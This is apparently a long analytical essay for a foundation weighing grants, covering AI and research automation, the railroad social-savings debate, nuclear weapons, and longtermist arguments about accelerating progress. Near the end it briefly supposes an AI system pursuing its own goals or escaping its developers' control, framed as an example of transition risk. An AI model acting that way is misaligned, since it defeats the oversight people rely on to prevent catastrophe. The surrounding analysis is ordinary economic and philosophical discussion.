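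Halperin, Whitfill, Wu and Trammell all co-wrote the paper with the 15% threshold, so these results are less opposed than they look. The six-year result depends on AI fully automating software research, which it had not done by late 2026. But OpenAI's research agents have improved so quickly that machines seem unlikely to take over computer work at only the average pace of the past 70 years. A rapid acceleration in software, with slower change wherever work depends on physical trials or public permission, seems more likely than either simulation applied to the whole economy.

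The practical difference for the foundation is how long a weak link stays weak. A network of hospitals for drug trials that takes five years to build might be useful for decades in the slow simulation, but for only one year if AI transforms the economy within six. Even then, the network could speed up trials of the first medicines that AI designs.

### AlphaFold and the archive behind it

AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, shows that a technology can replace an input that was needed to create it. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape in the laboratory often meant growing crystals of the protein and measuring how they scattered X-rays, which could take months or years. The version DeepMind presented in 2020 often came close to laboratory accuracy, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200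 million proteins. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold as an example of AI automating part of research.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Laboratories around the world had measured these structures one at a time and shared them. Since 1994, researchers had also run regular contests in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, which gave DeepMind a fair test of its system.

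AlphaFold therefore lowered the value of measuring the shape of one more ordinary protein, because it can usually predict the shape well enough. But it raised the value of testing what a protein does in a cell, or whether a drug that fits the protein is safe, because scientists now have far more shapes to work from. Measuring the proteins that AlphaFold gets wrong is still useful, both to learn their shapes and to train better systems.

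Under the replacement formula, a funder in 1995 who knew that AI would predict most protein structures within 25 years would have placed less value on any structure that nobody needed before 2020. For a single laboratory, that would have been roughly right, because AlphaFold would have worked about as well with one structure fewer. But if every funder had done the same, the archive would have been much smaller and AlphaFold might have come much later. Haggstrom's two simultaneous proofs raised the same problem.

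The formula treats the technology's arrival date as fixed, so it leaves out any value a project has as an input to the technology. That value is largest for reliable measurements that a machine can't work out by reasoning and that their owners are willing to share. For example, somebody still has to collect records of foot disease in farmed chickens, and those records could have this value if a future AI system learns from them how to keep the birds healthy.

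## What railroads and nuclear weapons show about technologies thought to change everything

People have made similar claims about earlier technologies. Until about 1960, most historians treated the railroad as indispensable to American growth, and in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that nuclear weapons would determine humanity's future by 2000. Enough time has passed to check both claims, though the railroad's importance has been hard to judge. Estimates of its value to the United States in 1890 range from less than 3% of national output to more than a quarter.

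### Fogel's test of the railroad

The evidence that railroads drove American economic growth looked overwhelming. In 1851–52, boats carried six times as much American freight as trains, but by 1889 trains carried five times as much as boats. Chicago overtook St. Louis as the commercial centre of the West because it had better rail connections. The economist W. W. Rostow called the railroad "historically the most powerful single initiator of take-offs". He used "take-off" to mean the point at which an economy begins to sustain its own growth.

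The economic historian Robert Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that the switch from boats to trains shows only that trains had an advantage, not how large it was. If trains and boats do nearly the same job, trains will win almost all the traffic even if they are only slightly cheaper. In a 1964 book, Fogel attacked what he called the "axiom of indispensability", the belief that the economy had no good alternative to the railroad and could not have produced one.

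Fogel measured the railroad's importance by its *social saving*. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines this as the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it did after an innovation, without the innovation. As a formula,

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought at the new price.

If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

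Fogel began with the wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from Midwestern markets such as Chicago to the East and South in 1890. Water freight charges were lower than rail charges, so he had to estimate the costs of water transport that these charges left out.

| Extra cost of using water instead of rail, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Lost cargo | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | 16 |
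| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and water routes closed for five months a year | 48 |
| Wagon trips to cities away from water | 20 |
| Construction costs that taxpayers had covered | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

National output was about $12 billion, so the saving was about 0.6% of it. Even if the railroads had carried these goods for free, the saving would have been only 1.3%.

Getting crops from farms to the Midwestern markets was a bigger problem, because farmers without a railroad would have needed wagons. Moving a ton one mile cost about 23 cents by wagon and less than a cent by train or riverboat. Fogel assumed that farmers would abandon all land more than 40 miles from navigable water. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) breaks his result down into $154 million a year in lost land rents and $94 million in extra transport costs elsewhere. Together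 with a slightly revised figure for long-distance trade, these losses came to 2.7% of national output.

Fogel also designed 37 canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that Americans might have built if they had no railroads. He studied the terrain and gradients as a canal engineer would. With these canals and better roads, the loss on farm goods fell to 1.8%. He then extended his results to other freight, though not to passengers, and concluded that the railroads' total value was at most 4.7% of national output.

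Fogel calculated in 1962 that losing 1% of national income would have set the economy back by about three months. The economic historian Lance Davis, reviewing Fogel's 1964 book, gives three months as the delay from having no railroads at all. But at Fogel's rate, a 4.7% loss would mean a delay of about fourteen months.

Fogel shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in economics. In its *Press release*, the prize committee concluded from his railroad research that many specific technical changes together, rather than a few great innovations, had determined economic development. If true, that is a strong argument for broad progress, but finding a good substitute for railroads doesn't prove that every other great innovation had one.

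### What the social saving leaves out

The social saving formula assumes that people would buy the same quantity at the old price. They would actually ship and travel less, so the formula overstates what they would lose. If an innovation cuts a price to a tenth and people spend the same total amount whatever the price, the true benefit to buyers is only 26% of the social saving, according to Leunig.

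Fogel accepted this objection in 1979 and wrote that it was time to estimate how demand responds to price instead of guessing. Allowing for such a response would lower his figure for farm goods by 28%. This helped his argument that even an exaggerated estimate was small.

Other critics questioned Fogel's hypothetical canals. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), he replied that doubling their construction cost would have raised the loss on farm goods only from 1.8% to 1.9%. A later objection, which is harder to answer, is that competition from trains had probably lowered the 1890 water rates he used. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001), the economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz found that railroads had weakened monopolies in water transport, such as dockworkers' unions at New Orleans and other places where cargo had to change vessels. These unions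 could demand two to three times the wages of other freight handlers.

The economist Paul David raised the most important objection, that cheap transport can make other industries more productive. Sears, the mail-order company, had a 786-page catalogue by 1897. It kept costs down by buying and storing goods on a huge scale, which it could do only because trains could deliver them across the country. The social saving includes what Sears saved on freight but not what its customers gained from this scale. David thought such effects might make the true benefit ten times as large, though Leunig notes that he gave no examples of industries where this had happened.

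The value of a railroad also depends on what it replaces. In Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, railroads were worth an estimated 20–40% of national income, roughly, around 1910. Fogel calculated that American railroads would have been worth more than a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative.

### How 3% became 27%

Comparing counties with and without railroads would misestimate the railroads' value, because a new line can also help distant towns that trade along it or hurt a river port that loses its captive customers. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore calculated each county's *market access* in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016). A county's market access is higher when it can trade cheaply with many people elsewhere. They then measured how farmland prices rose as the growing rail network improved market access between 1870 and 1890.

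Donaldson and Hornbeck found that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that new canals or better roads could have prevented only a small part of the loss. All the country's farmland produced an annual return of only 5.35% of national output, so a 60% cut would have reduced national output by 3.2%, not far from Fogel's estimate of 2.7%.

The large jump came when Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped the assumption behind both earlier estimates that the economy was efficient. In an efficient economy, a factory expands until its last dollar of labour and materials produces only a dollar's worth of goods. If it shrinks a little because transport gets more expensive, society loses those goods but frees resources of equal value, so the only net loss is the extra cost of transport.

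Hornbeck and Rotemberg used census records to show that American factories had stopped expanding too early, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or because they kept output low to charge more. On average, 87 cents' worth of inputs produced a dollar's worth of goods, so when a factory shrank, society lost 13 cents for every dollar of goods the factory no longer made.

A rough version of their calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is this gap, 0.132. The second is the fall in inputs without railroads, about two-thirds, or 1.11 in natural logarithms. The third is the ratio of total sales to national output, 1.6, which is above 1 because firms sell to one another. The product is 0.234, which converts from logarithms to a loss of about 21%. The full estimate is higher, at 26.7%, partly because the remaining activity would have moved towards counties where the gap was smaller.

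Inputs fall so far because this version of the model assumes people would have settled in the United States only if wages were as good as they actually were. Without railroads, the population would have been 66% smaller. If the population had stayed the same, the loss would have been only 5.5%, though workers' living standards would have fallen by a third.

| Estimate for 1890 | Main assumption | Loss as share of national output |
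|---|---|---|
| Fogel, farm goods | People ship the same goods, and land far from water is lost | 2.7% |
| Fogel, all freight | The result for farm goods extends to other goods | at most 4.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | The loss shows up in farmland prices | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Population stays the same | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Population is 33% smaller | 14% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Wages stay the same, so population is 66% smaller | 26.7% |
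| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The same, but with Fogel's canals | 23.5% |

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figures leave out the direct cost of more expensive transport, so they come on top of the earlier estimates.

The answer changed mainly because economists changed what they counted. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate of the loss in land values, 3.5% of national output, almost matches the earlier 3.2%. If they had assumed an efficient economy, their additional loss would have been zero. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, concludes that social savings are "not a meaningful upper bound". That seems right wherever an innovation greatly expands other work that was already worth more than it cost.

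The 27% figure describes a United States with a third of its actual population, and it leaves out whatever the missing people would have produced elsewhere. The version with a fixed population is probably the better guide to what railroads did for humanity, rather than for the United States. Even in that version, living standards fall by a third, which is hard to reconcile with the view that railroads barely mattered.

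Most of the benefit of railroads went to people outside the industry. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that investment in railroads earned society 48% a year, of which the railroads kept only 7%. A forecast of AI companies' profits could similarly miss most of AI's effect on the economy.

Their model is also relevant to the foundation's institutional reforms. Removing every gap between the cost and value of inputs, while keeping the railroads, would have raised national productivity by 30% with the same population. That is several times the 5.5% loss from removing the railroads. But nobody knows how to remove every such gap, and Hornbeck says it is hard to make places more efficient and easy to expand activity in inefficient ones. A government that can't fix its credit markets may still gain a lot from a new technology.

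### The slow start of steam

The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that steam power was worth only about 0.2% of British national income in 1800, about thirty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Leunig compares this with Dan Bogart's estimate that toll roads were worth at least 1.65% in 1815. By these figures, toll roads were worth about eight times as much as steam power.

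Steam became far more important after decades of other investment. Engineers developed high-pressure engines that used less coal, mining companies dug deeper, and factory owners bought machines for the engines to drive. This investment included railroads, and by 1890 the American network had cost about $8 billion, two-thirds of a year's national output. According to *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997), some historians think British living standards did not rise until the mid-1840s, two generations after the first great breakthroughs.

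An investor in 1800 who foresaw that steam would replace horses might have decided not to build a toll road. But the first steam railway between two major British cities, Liverpool and Manchester, opened only in 1830. A toll road between them would have had thirty years of traffic by then, and many other roads would have had longer. In the replacement formula, the investor would have been right about s, the share of the job that steam would take over, but would have badly underestimated the delay.

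Other innovations spread much faster. Between 1909 and 1916, Ford's production line helped cut the price of a Model T from $960 to $360, and Leunig puts the social saving in 1916 at about 1% of American national output. The true benefit was smaller, because far fewer people would have bought the car at the old price. If buyers would have spent the same total amount at either price, the benefit was about half as large. Even at that size, one company's method of making one car was worth more to America, as a share of national output, than steam was to Britain in 1800.

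### Russell's forecast

In his 1951 essay "The Future of Man", Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would gain a monopoly of all the major weapons of war. None of these had happened by 2000. Several rival states had nuclear weapons, and nobody had used one in war since 1945.

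Russell's forecast left out the possibility of a long and dangerous stalemate. The argument that AI will either solve every problem or kill everyone has the same weakness, because it also leaves out the futures in between.

Nuclear weapons didn't replace ordinary armies either. They are too destructive for most of what governments use force to achieve. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam with conventional weapons, and failed to win in Vietnam despite its nuclear arsenal. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain retook them with ships, aircraft and infantry.

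Nuclear weapons made diplomacy more valuable, because a failed negotiation could now lead to millions of deaths. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders reached a settlement through letters and private meetings between their representatives. The next year, their governments set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. These agreements were aimed at the dangers of nuclear weapons, but they relied on skills that diplomats had developed long before the bomb.

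Work unrelated to nuclear weapons also brought lasting benefits. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and people have benefited for more than four decades since. Such a long campaign could have been worthwhile even to someone who accepted Russell's forecast in 1951. If this person put the chance of catastrophe by 2000 at 50%, or about 1.4% a year, and used a discount rate of 2%, a project with a permanent benefit would still have kept 59% of its value.

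The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove the danger was small. If the chance of one by 2000 had been 30%, the world would still probably have avoided it. And if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to say Russell was right. The record is much stronger evidence against his confidence that the stalemate would end by 2000 than against his fear of war.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

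Fogel's point about traffic also applies to AI. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) describes a business-school class in which students learn to ask of any new technology, "What is it substituting for?" Companies now use AI to write most of their code, which shows that it is cheaper or better for that work, but not by how much. OpenAI came closer to measuring AI's value when it asked researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep their AI agents.

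The railroad replaced its close substitutes. Americans abandoned canals that had cost about $27 million to build, but farms and factories became more valuable because they could reach more customers. Diplomacy also became more valuable after 1945. The weak-link model predicts such gains for work that a technology needs but can't do.

The comparison with AI is limited because railroads and nuclear weapons could not do research, run factories or govern a country. People still had to do that work, so there was always plenty of it for the technology to make more valuable. AI can already do some research. It could take over many of the jobs that it first makes more valuable, and it could also speed up the complementary investments that took decades with steam.

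The nuclear stalemate is an equally uncertain guide to the safety of AI. Nuclear weapons do nothing until people decide to launch them, so restraint by a few governments has been enough to prevent a nuclear war. But an AI system pursuing its own goals could cause a disaster that no government chose.

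## Whether faster progress changes the outcome or only its date

Fogel expressed the railroad's importance partly as how long the American economy would have been delayed without it. If delay were the only effect, a country without railroads would have had much the same history slightly later. But some events lead to outcomes that would not otherwise have happened. A foundation that cares about the far future needs to know whether its grants change the eventual outcome or only how soon it arrives.

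### Speed and trajectory

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, describes the world's *trajectory* as a set of graphs showing how wealth, technology, happiness and culture develop over time. Speeding up development moves the world along these graphs more quickly, while a *trajectory change* alters the graphs themselves. Thomas Edison's light bulb only sped up development, because someone else would have invented one later. The US Constitution changed the trajectory, because the group of men who wrote it could easily have written something different, and later generations have found it hard to amend. An existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change.

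The foundation's drug programme would mostly help patients directly and speed up medicine a little. The safety grant is meant to change the long-term outcome. The institutional reforms could speed up progress or change its outcome. If other officials would have found the same way to issue permits ten years later, the reforms save ten years. Their effects could last much longer if they create rules that later governments can't easily undo.

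Beckstead thinks changing humanity's long-term trajectory matters far more than speeding up progress. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Together these give an expected future of 10 billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. He doubts that people could speed up progress in this period by more than a few decades. Nearly all of the 10 billion years comes from the one-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, so anyone who distrusts such small chances will see a much smaller difference between reducing extinction risk and speeding up progress.

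Beckstead thinks speed can still matter, because it can affect humanity's trajectory. If humanity gets through a dangerous century in 99 years instead of 100, there is less time for a nuclear war. Using admittedly speculative figures, he estimates that this would cut extinction risk by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years. He accepts that someone else might use rough figures to estimate a loss of 100 years instead, but he finds it unlikely that all such effects cancel out.

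### Christiano's argument

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked *How useful is “Progress”?* in 2013 and gave a fuller answer the next year. He accepts that progress has improved life for centuries, which people often use to argue that more of it will probably improve life further. But he thinks the cause of this pattern is well understood. Better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them develop the next technology. Once we know this, he argues, the historical pattern is no evidence about times when the mechanism no longer works.

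The mechanism has to weaken eventually. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would multiply by about 10^86, and our galaxy has only about 10^68 atoms. Christiano therefore expects people in the distant future to live in a "saturated" world, where progress is mostly complete. Faster progress now would bring that world about sooner without making it better. If the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been a much better time to live, but the same later events would have followed a hundred years early.

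Christiano argues that faster progress does little to help society survive dangers along the way. People create nearly all the dangers that could permanently alter the future, mostly through new technology, so faster progress brings the problems forward almost as quickly as the remedies. Suppose a new kind of bioweapon is due in 2050 and a good defence against it in 2055. Moving all progress forward by a year changes the dates to 2049 and 2054, which still leaves the world defenceless for five years. Moving only the defence forward by five years closes the gap. Christiano considers this kind of differential progress about ten times as important as progress in general.

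A permanent increase in speed, by contrast, would shorten the gap as well as move it. Some economists have developed a related idea in growth models where wealth also buys safety.

Christiano thinks society greatly underestimates the benefits of progress, and that progress should be the main concern of anyone who cares only about the next few generations. He argues that reducing poverty will probably improve life for the next 200 years, but that there is little reason to think it improves the very long run. He thought faster AI would be "a huge boon for this generation's welfare", but that understanding where AI is going was probably more important. His argument doesn't depend on AI, and he says he could have made it just as well in 1500.

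### Asteroids, momentum and steering

One commenter thought Christiano had neglected threats such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens. Their timing would not depend on human progress, but a more advanced society would be more likely to survive them. Christiano put the combined risk below 0.01% a year. The commenter replied that even 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years.

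Christiano's reply is correct. Suppose the danger lasts until people can deflect any asteroid, a thousand years from now. Gaining that ability a year sooner leaves 999 dangerous years instead of 1,000, so it removes only one year's risk, however long the whole period is. Work aimed directly at natural risks can probably achieve the same reduction for less money. Cutting the natural risk by 1% for a year would do as much good as speeding up all human progress by 1% for a year, and the world spends very little on defence against asteroids and supervolcanoes.

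Others suggested that progress has momentum, because a growing society may be more cooperative and better at solving problems. Christiano found this interesting but speculative. The benefit may come from being rich rather than from growing, and a society that grows slowly will eventually be just as rich. He also saw no sign of a general stall in the past thousand years. But if Crawford is right that progress is fragile, a society that slows down might never reach the saturated world, and faster progress would then change the outcome as well as its date.

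The most practical objection was that people know how to speed up progress but have little idea how to steer it. Christiano answered that research on institutions, human thinking and decision-making had already achieved some success. But it is still hard to tell in advance which research is safe. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* points out that early nuclear physicists might have foreseen large explosives, but learned only later that their work would lead to weapons that could destroy cities.

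But nobody can really avoid steering. As a commenter on a later essay by Ord noted, nobody can advance science, wealth, law and morality all by the same amount. Every project advances some of them more than others. The foundation's drug programme would advance medicine but not diplomacy, so the foundation would be choosing a direction even if it cared only about speed.

Both camps can support institutional reform. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), Cowen wrote that good institutions are the best way to get both growth and stability, and that improving them covers most of the choices people actually face. He admitted he had no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict, and AI may well be such a case.

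### Ord's missing year

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord imagines a burst of progress that leaves everything, from science to moral norms, permanently one year ahead of where it would have been. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends humanity. If humanity ends because the sun burns out, the date stays the same whatever people do. But if it ends because of something people invent, they would reach that invention, and go extinct, a year sooner.

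Suppose humanity's quality of life is worth 1 unit a year today, rises steadily to 10 over 300 years, and stays there until humanity ends in 10,000 years. If the end date doesn't move, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at quality 1 with a year at quality 10, for a gain of 9. If the end also comes a year sooner, nothing replaces the year at quality 1, for a loss of 1. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

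Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general formulas. If quality is v₀ today and v₁ at the end, then moving everything forward by d years changes the total value by about

(v₁ − v₀) × d if the end date is fixed, and −v₀ × d if the end moves too.

Let p be the probability that acceleration also brings the end forward. In the example, a year's head start has an expected value of 9 × (1 − p) − 1 × p, or 9 − 10p, so acceleration is worthwhile on these assumptions if p is below 90%. The threshold would be 99% if final quality were 100, and 50% if it were 2. The formula also covers partial shifts, so if a year of progress brings the end forward by six months, the gain is 9 − 5 = 4. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress, though its success depends on the future being much better than the present.

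Even in the best case, acceleration is worth much less than a modest gain in safety. A future of 10,000 years at a quality close to 10 is worth about 100,000 units. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 100 units, eleven times as much as a year's head start with a fixed end date. The gap widens if the future is longer. If humanity lasts a million years, a year's head start is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future.

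A year is also a large advance, which Ord thinks might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in during a year. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so at the average rate the foundation's $300 million would advance progress by about a minute and a half. A safety grant would match that by cutting extinction risk by about one in 4 billion. If the foundation could find broad projects 100 times as effective as average work, the safety grant would have to cut the risk by about one in 40 million. That still looks easy to achieve, but the grant might raise the risk instead.

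The table adds two other changes from Ord's framework.

| Change | If the end date is fixed | If the end moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everything happens one year sooner | +9 | −1 |
| Progress is 1% faster from now on | +13 | −980 |
| Extinction risk falls by 0.1 percentage points | about +100 | about +100 |
| Every future year is 0.1% better | about +100 | about +100 |

In this example, permanently faster progress risks a large loss for a small gain. If humanity's end date is fixed, humanity gets through the 300 years of improvement about three years sooner. If the end moves with progress, humanity goes through its whole future 1% faster and loses about 99 years at high quality. Lasting speed-ups may also be rare. The agricultural revolution sped up history, but people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so any one of those inventions probably only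 brought the change forward.

The last row of the table raises the same difficulty. A better moral idea improves every future year only if nobody would have come up with it later. Ord thinks such lasting improvements are most plausible when a society is about to lock in its values. Preventing extinction meets this condition more easily, since nobody can reverse extinction later.

### What the model leaves open

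Ord argues that the historical evidence for progress can't show whether faster progress changes when humanity ends, because people in the past could have enjoyed every benefit of progress while it was shortening humanity's future. He doesn't estimate how likely such a change is, and he says he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad.

The model also doesn't show that stagnation is safe. Stopping progress is very different from delaying it by a year. If quality stayed at 1 for 10,000 years, the total would be 10,000 units. If it rose to 10 as before and humanity died out after 2,000 years, the total would be nearly twice as much. One commenter on Ord's essay added that if a society stops advancing, its institutions may decay or its population may shrink, leaving it more vulnerable to disasters of every kind. Ord had already accepted that progress may need protection if it is fragile,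 but he noted that an argument for steady growth might support raising growth when it is 2% a year and not when it is 5%.

Another commenter doubted that any project's effects last long enough to matter at the end of human history. Ord replied that the date alone doesn't determine how people will live in the year 3000, so a head start for the whole of civilisation should persist. This is reasonable for the burst he imagines, but most real projects affect one field, and the rest of the world may catch up. In his framework, if the head start disappears when quality has reached 5, humanity gives up a year at quality 1 for an extra year at quality 5. It gains 4 units, and the end date doesn't change. A temporary head start is harmful only if the dangerous technology arrives before the head start fades, which could easily happen with AI.

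Progress could also help by skipping some of today's risk, as in Beckstead's nuclear example. In the 10,000-year future, skipping a year with an extinction risk of one in 100,000 is worth about 1 unit, just enough to make up for the year lost when the end moves. Ord estimates from the fossil record that all natural extinction risk is below one in 1,000 a century, or one in 100,000 a year. With these numbers, natural risks alone can't justify acceleration if the end moves, but risks that people have already created, such as nuclear war, might.

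*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts Ord's model but argues that faster progress is still a good bet. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and confined to one planet, so worlds where faster progress brings the end forward contain less value than worlds where the end date is fixed. If both kinds of world are equally likely, people should act as if they live in the more valuable kind, where faster progress helps.

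This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the extra value comes from fixed-end worlds being larger and lasting longer. The value of a head start depends only on the quality of the final year, not on how long the world lasts. In a moving-end world, the loss is 1 unit however badly that world turns out. With even odds and a final quality of 10, the expected gain is 4. The essay acknowledges that the answer changes if, for example, moving-end worlds are fifteen times as likely and fixed-end worlds are only ten times as valuable. With fifteen-to-one odds, the same example gives an expected loss of about 0.4.

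The model also assumes that life today is good overall. A commenter suggested that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs the value of human lives and that progress will eventually end factory farming. If so, the present year has negative value, and skipping it would be a gain even if the end also came earlier. Ord replied that this could well be correct but is very different from the usual case for progress.

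### Impatience and people alive today

All these calculations give a good year the same weight whenever it occurs. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a Progress Forum discussion, one reader's first reaction was that Ord seems to assume a discount rate of zero.

Discounting can reverse his result. If acceleration also brings the end forward, it gains 9 units over the 300 years of improvement and loses 10 units in the final year, a net loss of 1. At a discount rate of 2%, the gains are worth about 1.5 units today, while the loss, 10,000 years away, is worth practically nothing. Even a rate of 0.01% would make acceleration worthwhile.

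But discounting doesn't make acceleration worthwhile when the danger is close. If the same path ended in 30 years, a year's head start would bring discounted gains of about 0.7 and a discounted loss of about 1. At 2%, the gains outweigh the loss only if the end is more than about 50 years away. So two people can agree on a discount rate and still disagree about acceleration because only one of them expects AI to cause a catastrophe within decades.

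Ord rejects this kind of discounting because it treats people as less important merely for living later. Beckstead borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it. At a discount rate of 5%, an injury 10 years from now would count more than 100 times as much as the same injury 110 years from now. Discounting for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy later benefits is more reasonable. But Ord would account for that risk through uncertainty about how long the future lasts, so discounting for it as well would count it twice.

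Someone might instead care about everybody alive today and give no weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this position to see what follows. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent AI could keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching such an AI kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

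(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while people make AI safer, and usually finds it best to wait a few years at most. Suppose waiting ten years would halve the risk. At his assumed death rate, about 22% of people alive today would die in the meantime, so for them the delay is worthwhile only if the risk starts above about 35%. Discounting can move the best date either way. It favours waiting because centuries of extra life count for less, but it favours launching sooner if life after the launch would also be much better. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise calls a higher rate of time preference "a double-edged sword".

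In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds this focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped establish long-termism. Bostrom says he left out other important factors. The omission matters because, in the 10,000-year example, one extra percentage point of extinction risk removes about 1,000 units, more than a hundred times the most that a year's head start could gain.

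Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends a focus on the present because he thinks effects over billions of years are too uncertain to carry much weight. He notes that almost nobody would accept a devastating war because of calculated benefits over the next billion years. He supports accelerating AI largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. His argument from uncertainty is a good reason to distrust Beckstead's 10 billion expected years, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the fear of a catastrophe within decades, which would kill the same billions of people Barnett wants to help.

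## Whether a richer and more capable society handles a dangerous technology better

Faster progress could still change the outcome if it leaves people better able to deal with danger. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, sums up this idea as "Rich, technologically advanced nations have options." Such nations can put money and expertise into problems as they arise, so they don't need perfect foresight. If that is right, the foundation's drug programme and institutional reforms might achieve part of what the safety grant is meant to achieve. The essay's one condition is adequate governance, and much of the dispute is about whether the world has it.

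### Wealth, institutions, knowledge and trust

People who can barely afford food will accept a dangerous job or a smoky factory next door. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that a year of life in the United States in 2019 was worth about five times a person's annual consumption. They also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020. Three centuries earlier it apparently spent nothing, because hardly anyone had imagined humanity destroying itself. The trend fits the argument, but $100 million is only about a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the figure is far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much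 of the work against smaller disasters.

A richer society can also spend more on dangerous technology. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a draft paper, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that governments will spend on war and risky technology for fear of being conquered, however rich their people are. The Cold War supports his objection, since the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while it was the richest country in the world.

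Growth may also improve the institutions that let countries cooperate. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, lists trade, democracy and greater concern for the long term among the likely effects of growth, and quotes Shulman as saying that rising incomes go together with liberal values, stable democracy and peace. This is only a correlation, and peace and good government probably also help countries grow.

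Tomasik objects that these benefits seem to come from being rich, not from growing fast. Suppose AI arrives when average income reaches twice today's level. At 2% growth that takes 35 years, and at 4% about 18. People are equally rich when AI arrives in both cases, but in the slower one they have had 17 more years to improve their laws and ideas. Tomasik imagines medieval people advancing rapidly to the verge of general AI. They would have improved their institutions quickly too, but would have missed centuries of accumulated wisdom.

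If AI arrives in 20 years whatever the economy does, annual growth of 2% would make people 49% richer by then, and growth of 4% would make them 119% richer, so faster growth would leave them better prepared. The case for general growth depends heavily on how much growth affects when AI arrives. Shulman thinks the effect may be small. That seems plausible in 2026, because a few large companies pay for most of the leading research and would probably continue if growth slowed elsewhere.

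Strong evidence, including the eradication of smallpox, shows that knowledge yields countermeasures to natural diseases. The evidence is weaker for dangers that people create, because the biology that helps one laboratory design a vaccine can help another design a pathogen. No invention has yet given cities a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. The benefit of progress is uncertain even for natural disasters. *The basic argument* points out that a more advanced society might become so complex that a supervolcano or a small asteroid sets off a cascade of failures.

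Growth could reduce conflict by making people more trusting. Tomasik attributes this idea to the investor Peter Thiel: everyone can gain in a growing economy, while in a stagnant one people gain mainly at each other's expense. But hardship sometimes restrains governments. Tomasik cites the arms-control expert Steven Pifer's suggestion that a weaker economy might make Russia more interested in disarmament, and notes that many countries are too poor to pursue nuclear weapons. Better health might also help, since people with longer careers can use and pass on more of what they learn, but there is little evidence that it prevents wars.

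### Risk per year and risk at invention

Some dangers last as long as a technology exists. Nuclear weapons, for example, could cause a catastrophe in any year. Other dangers come from introducing something new, such as the first AI system able to escape its developers' control. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind *state risk* and the second *transition risk*.

A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over 100 years and 4.9% over 50, so halving the wait for the invention nearly halves the risk. But a one-off 10% risk at the moment of invention is still 10% if the invention comes 50 years sooner, unless people are better or worse prepared for it. The table combines the two risks, assuming that the yearly risk ends once people have survived the invention.

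| Years before invention | Risk per year | One-off risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | none | 9.5% |
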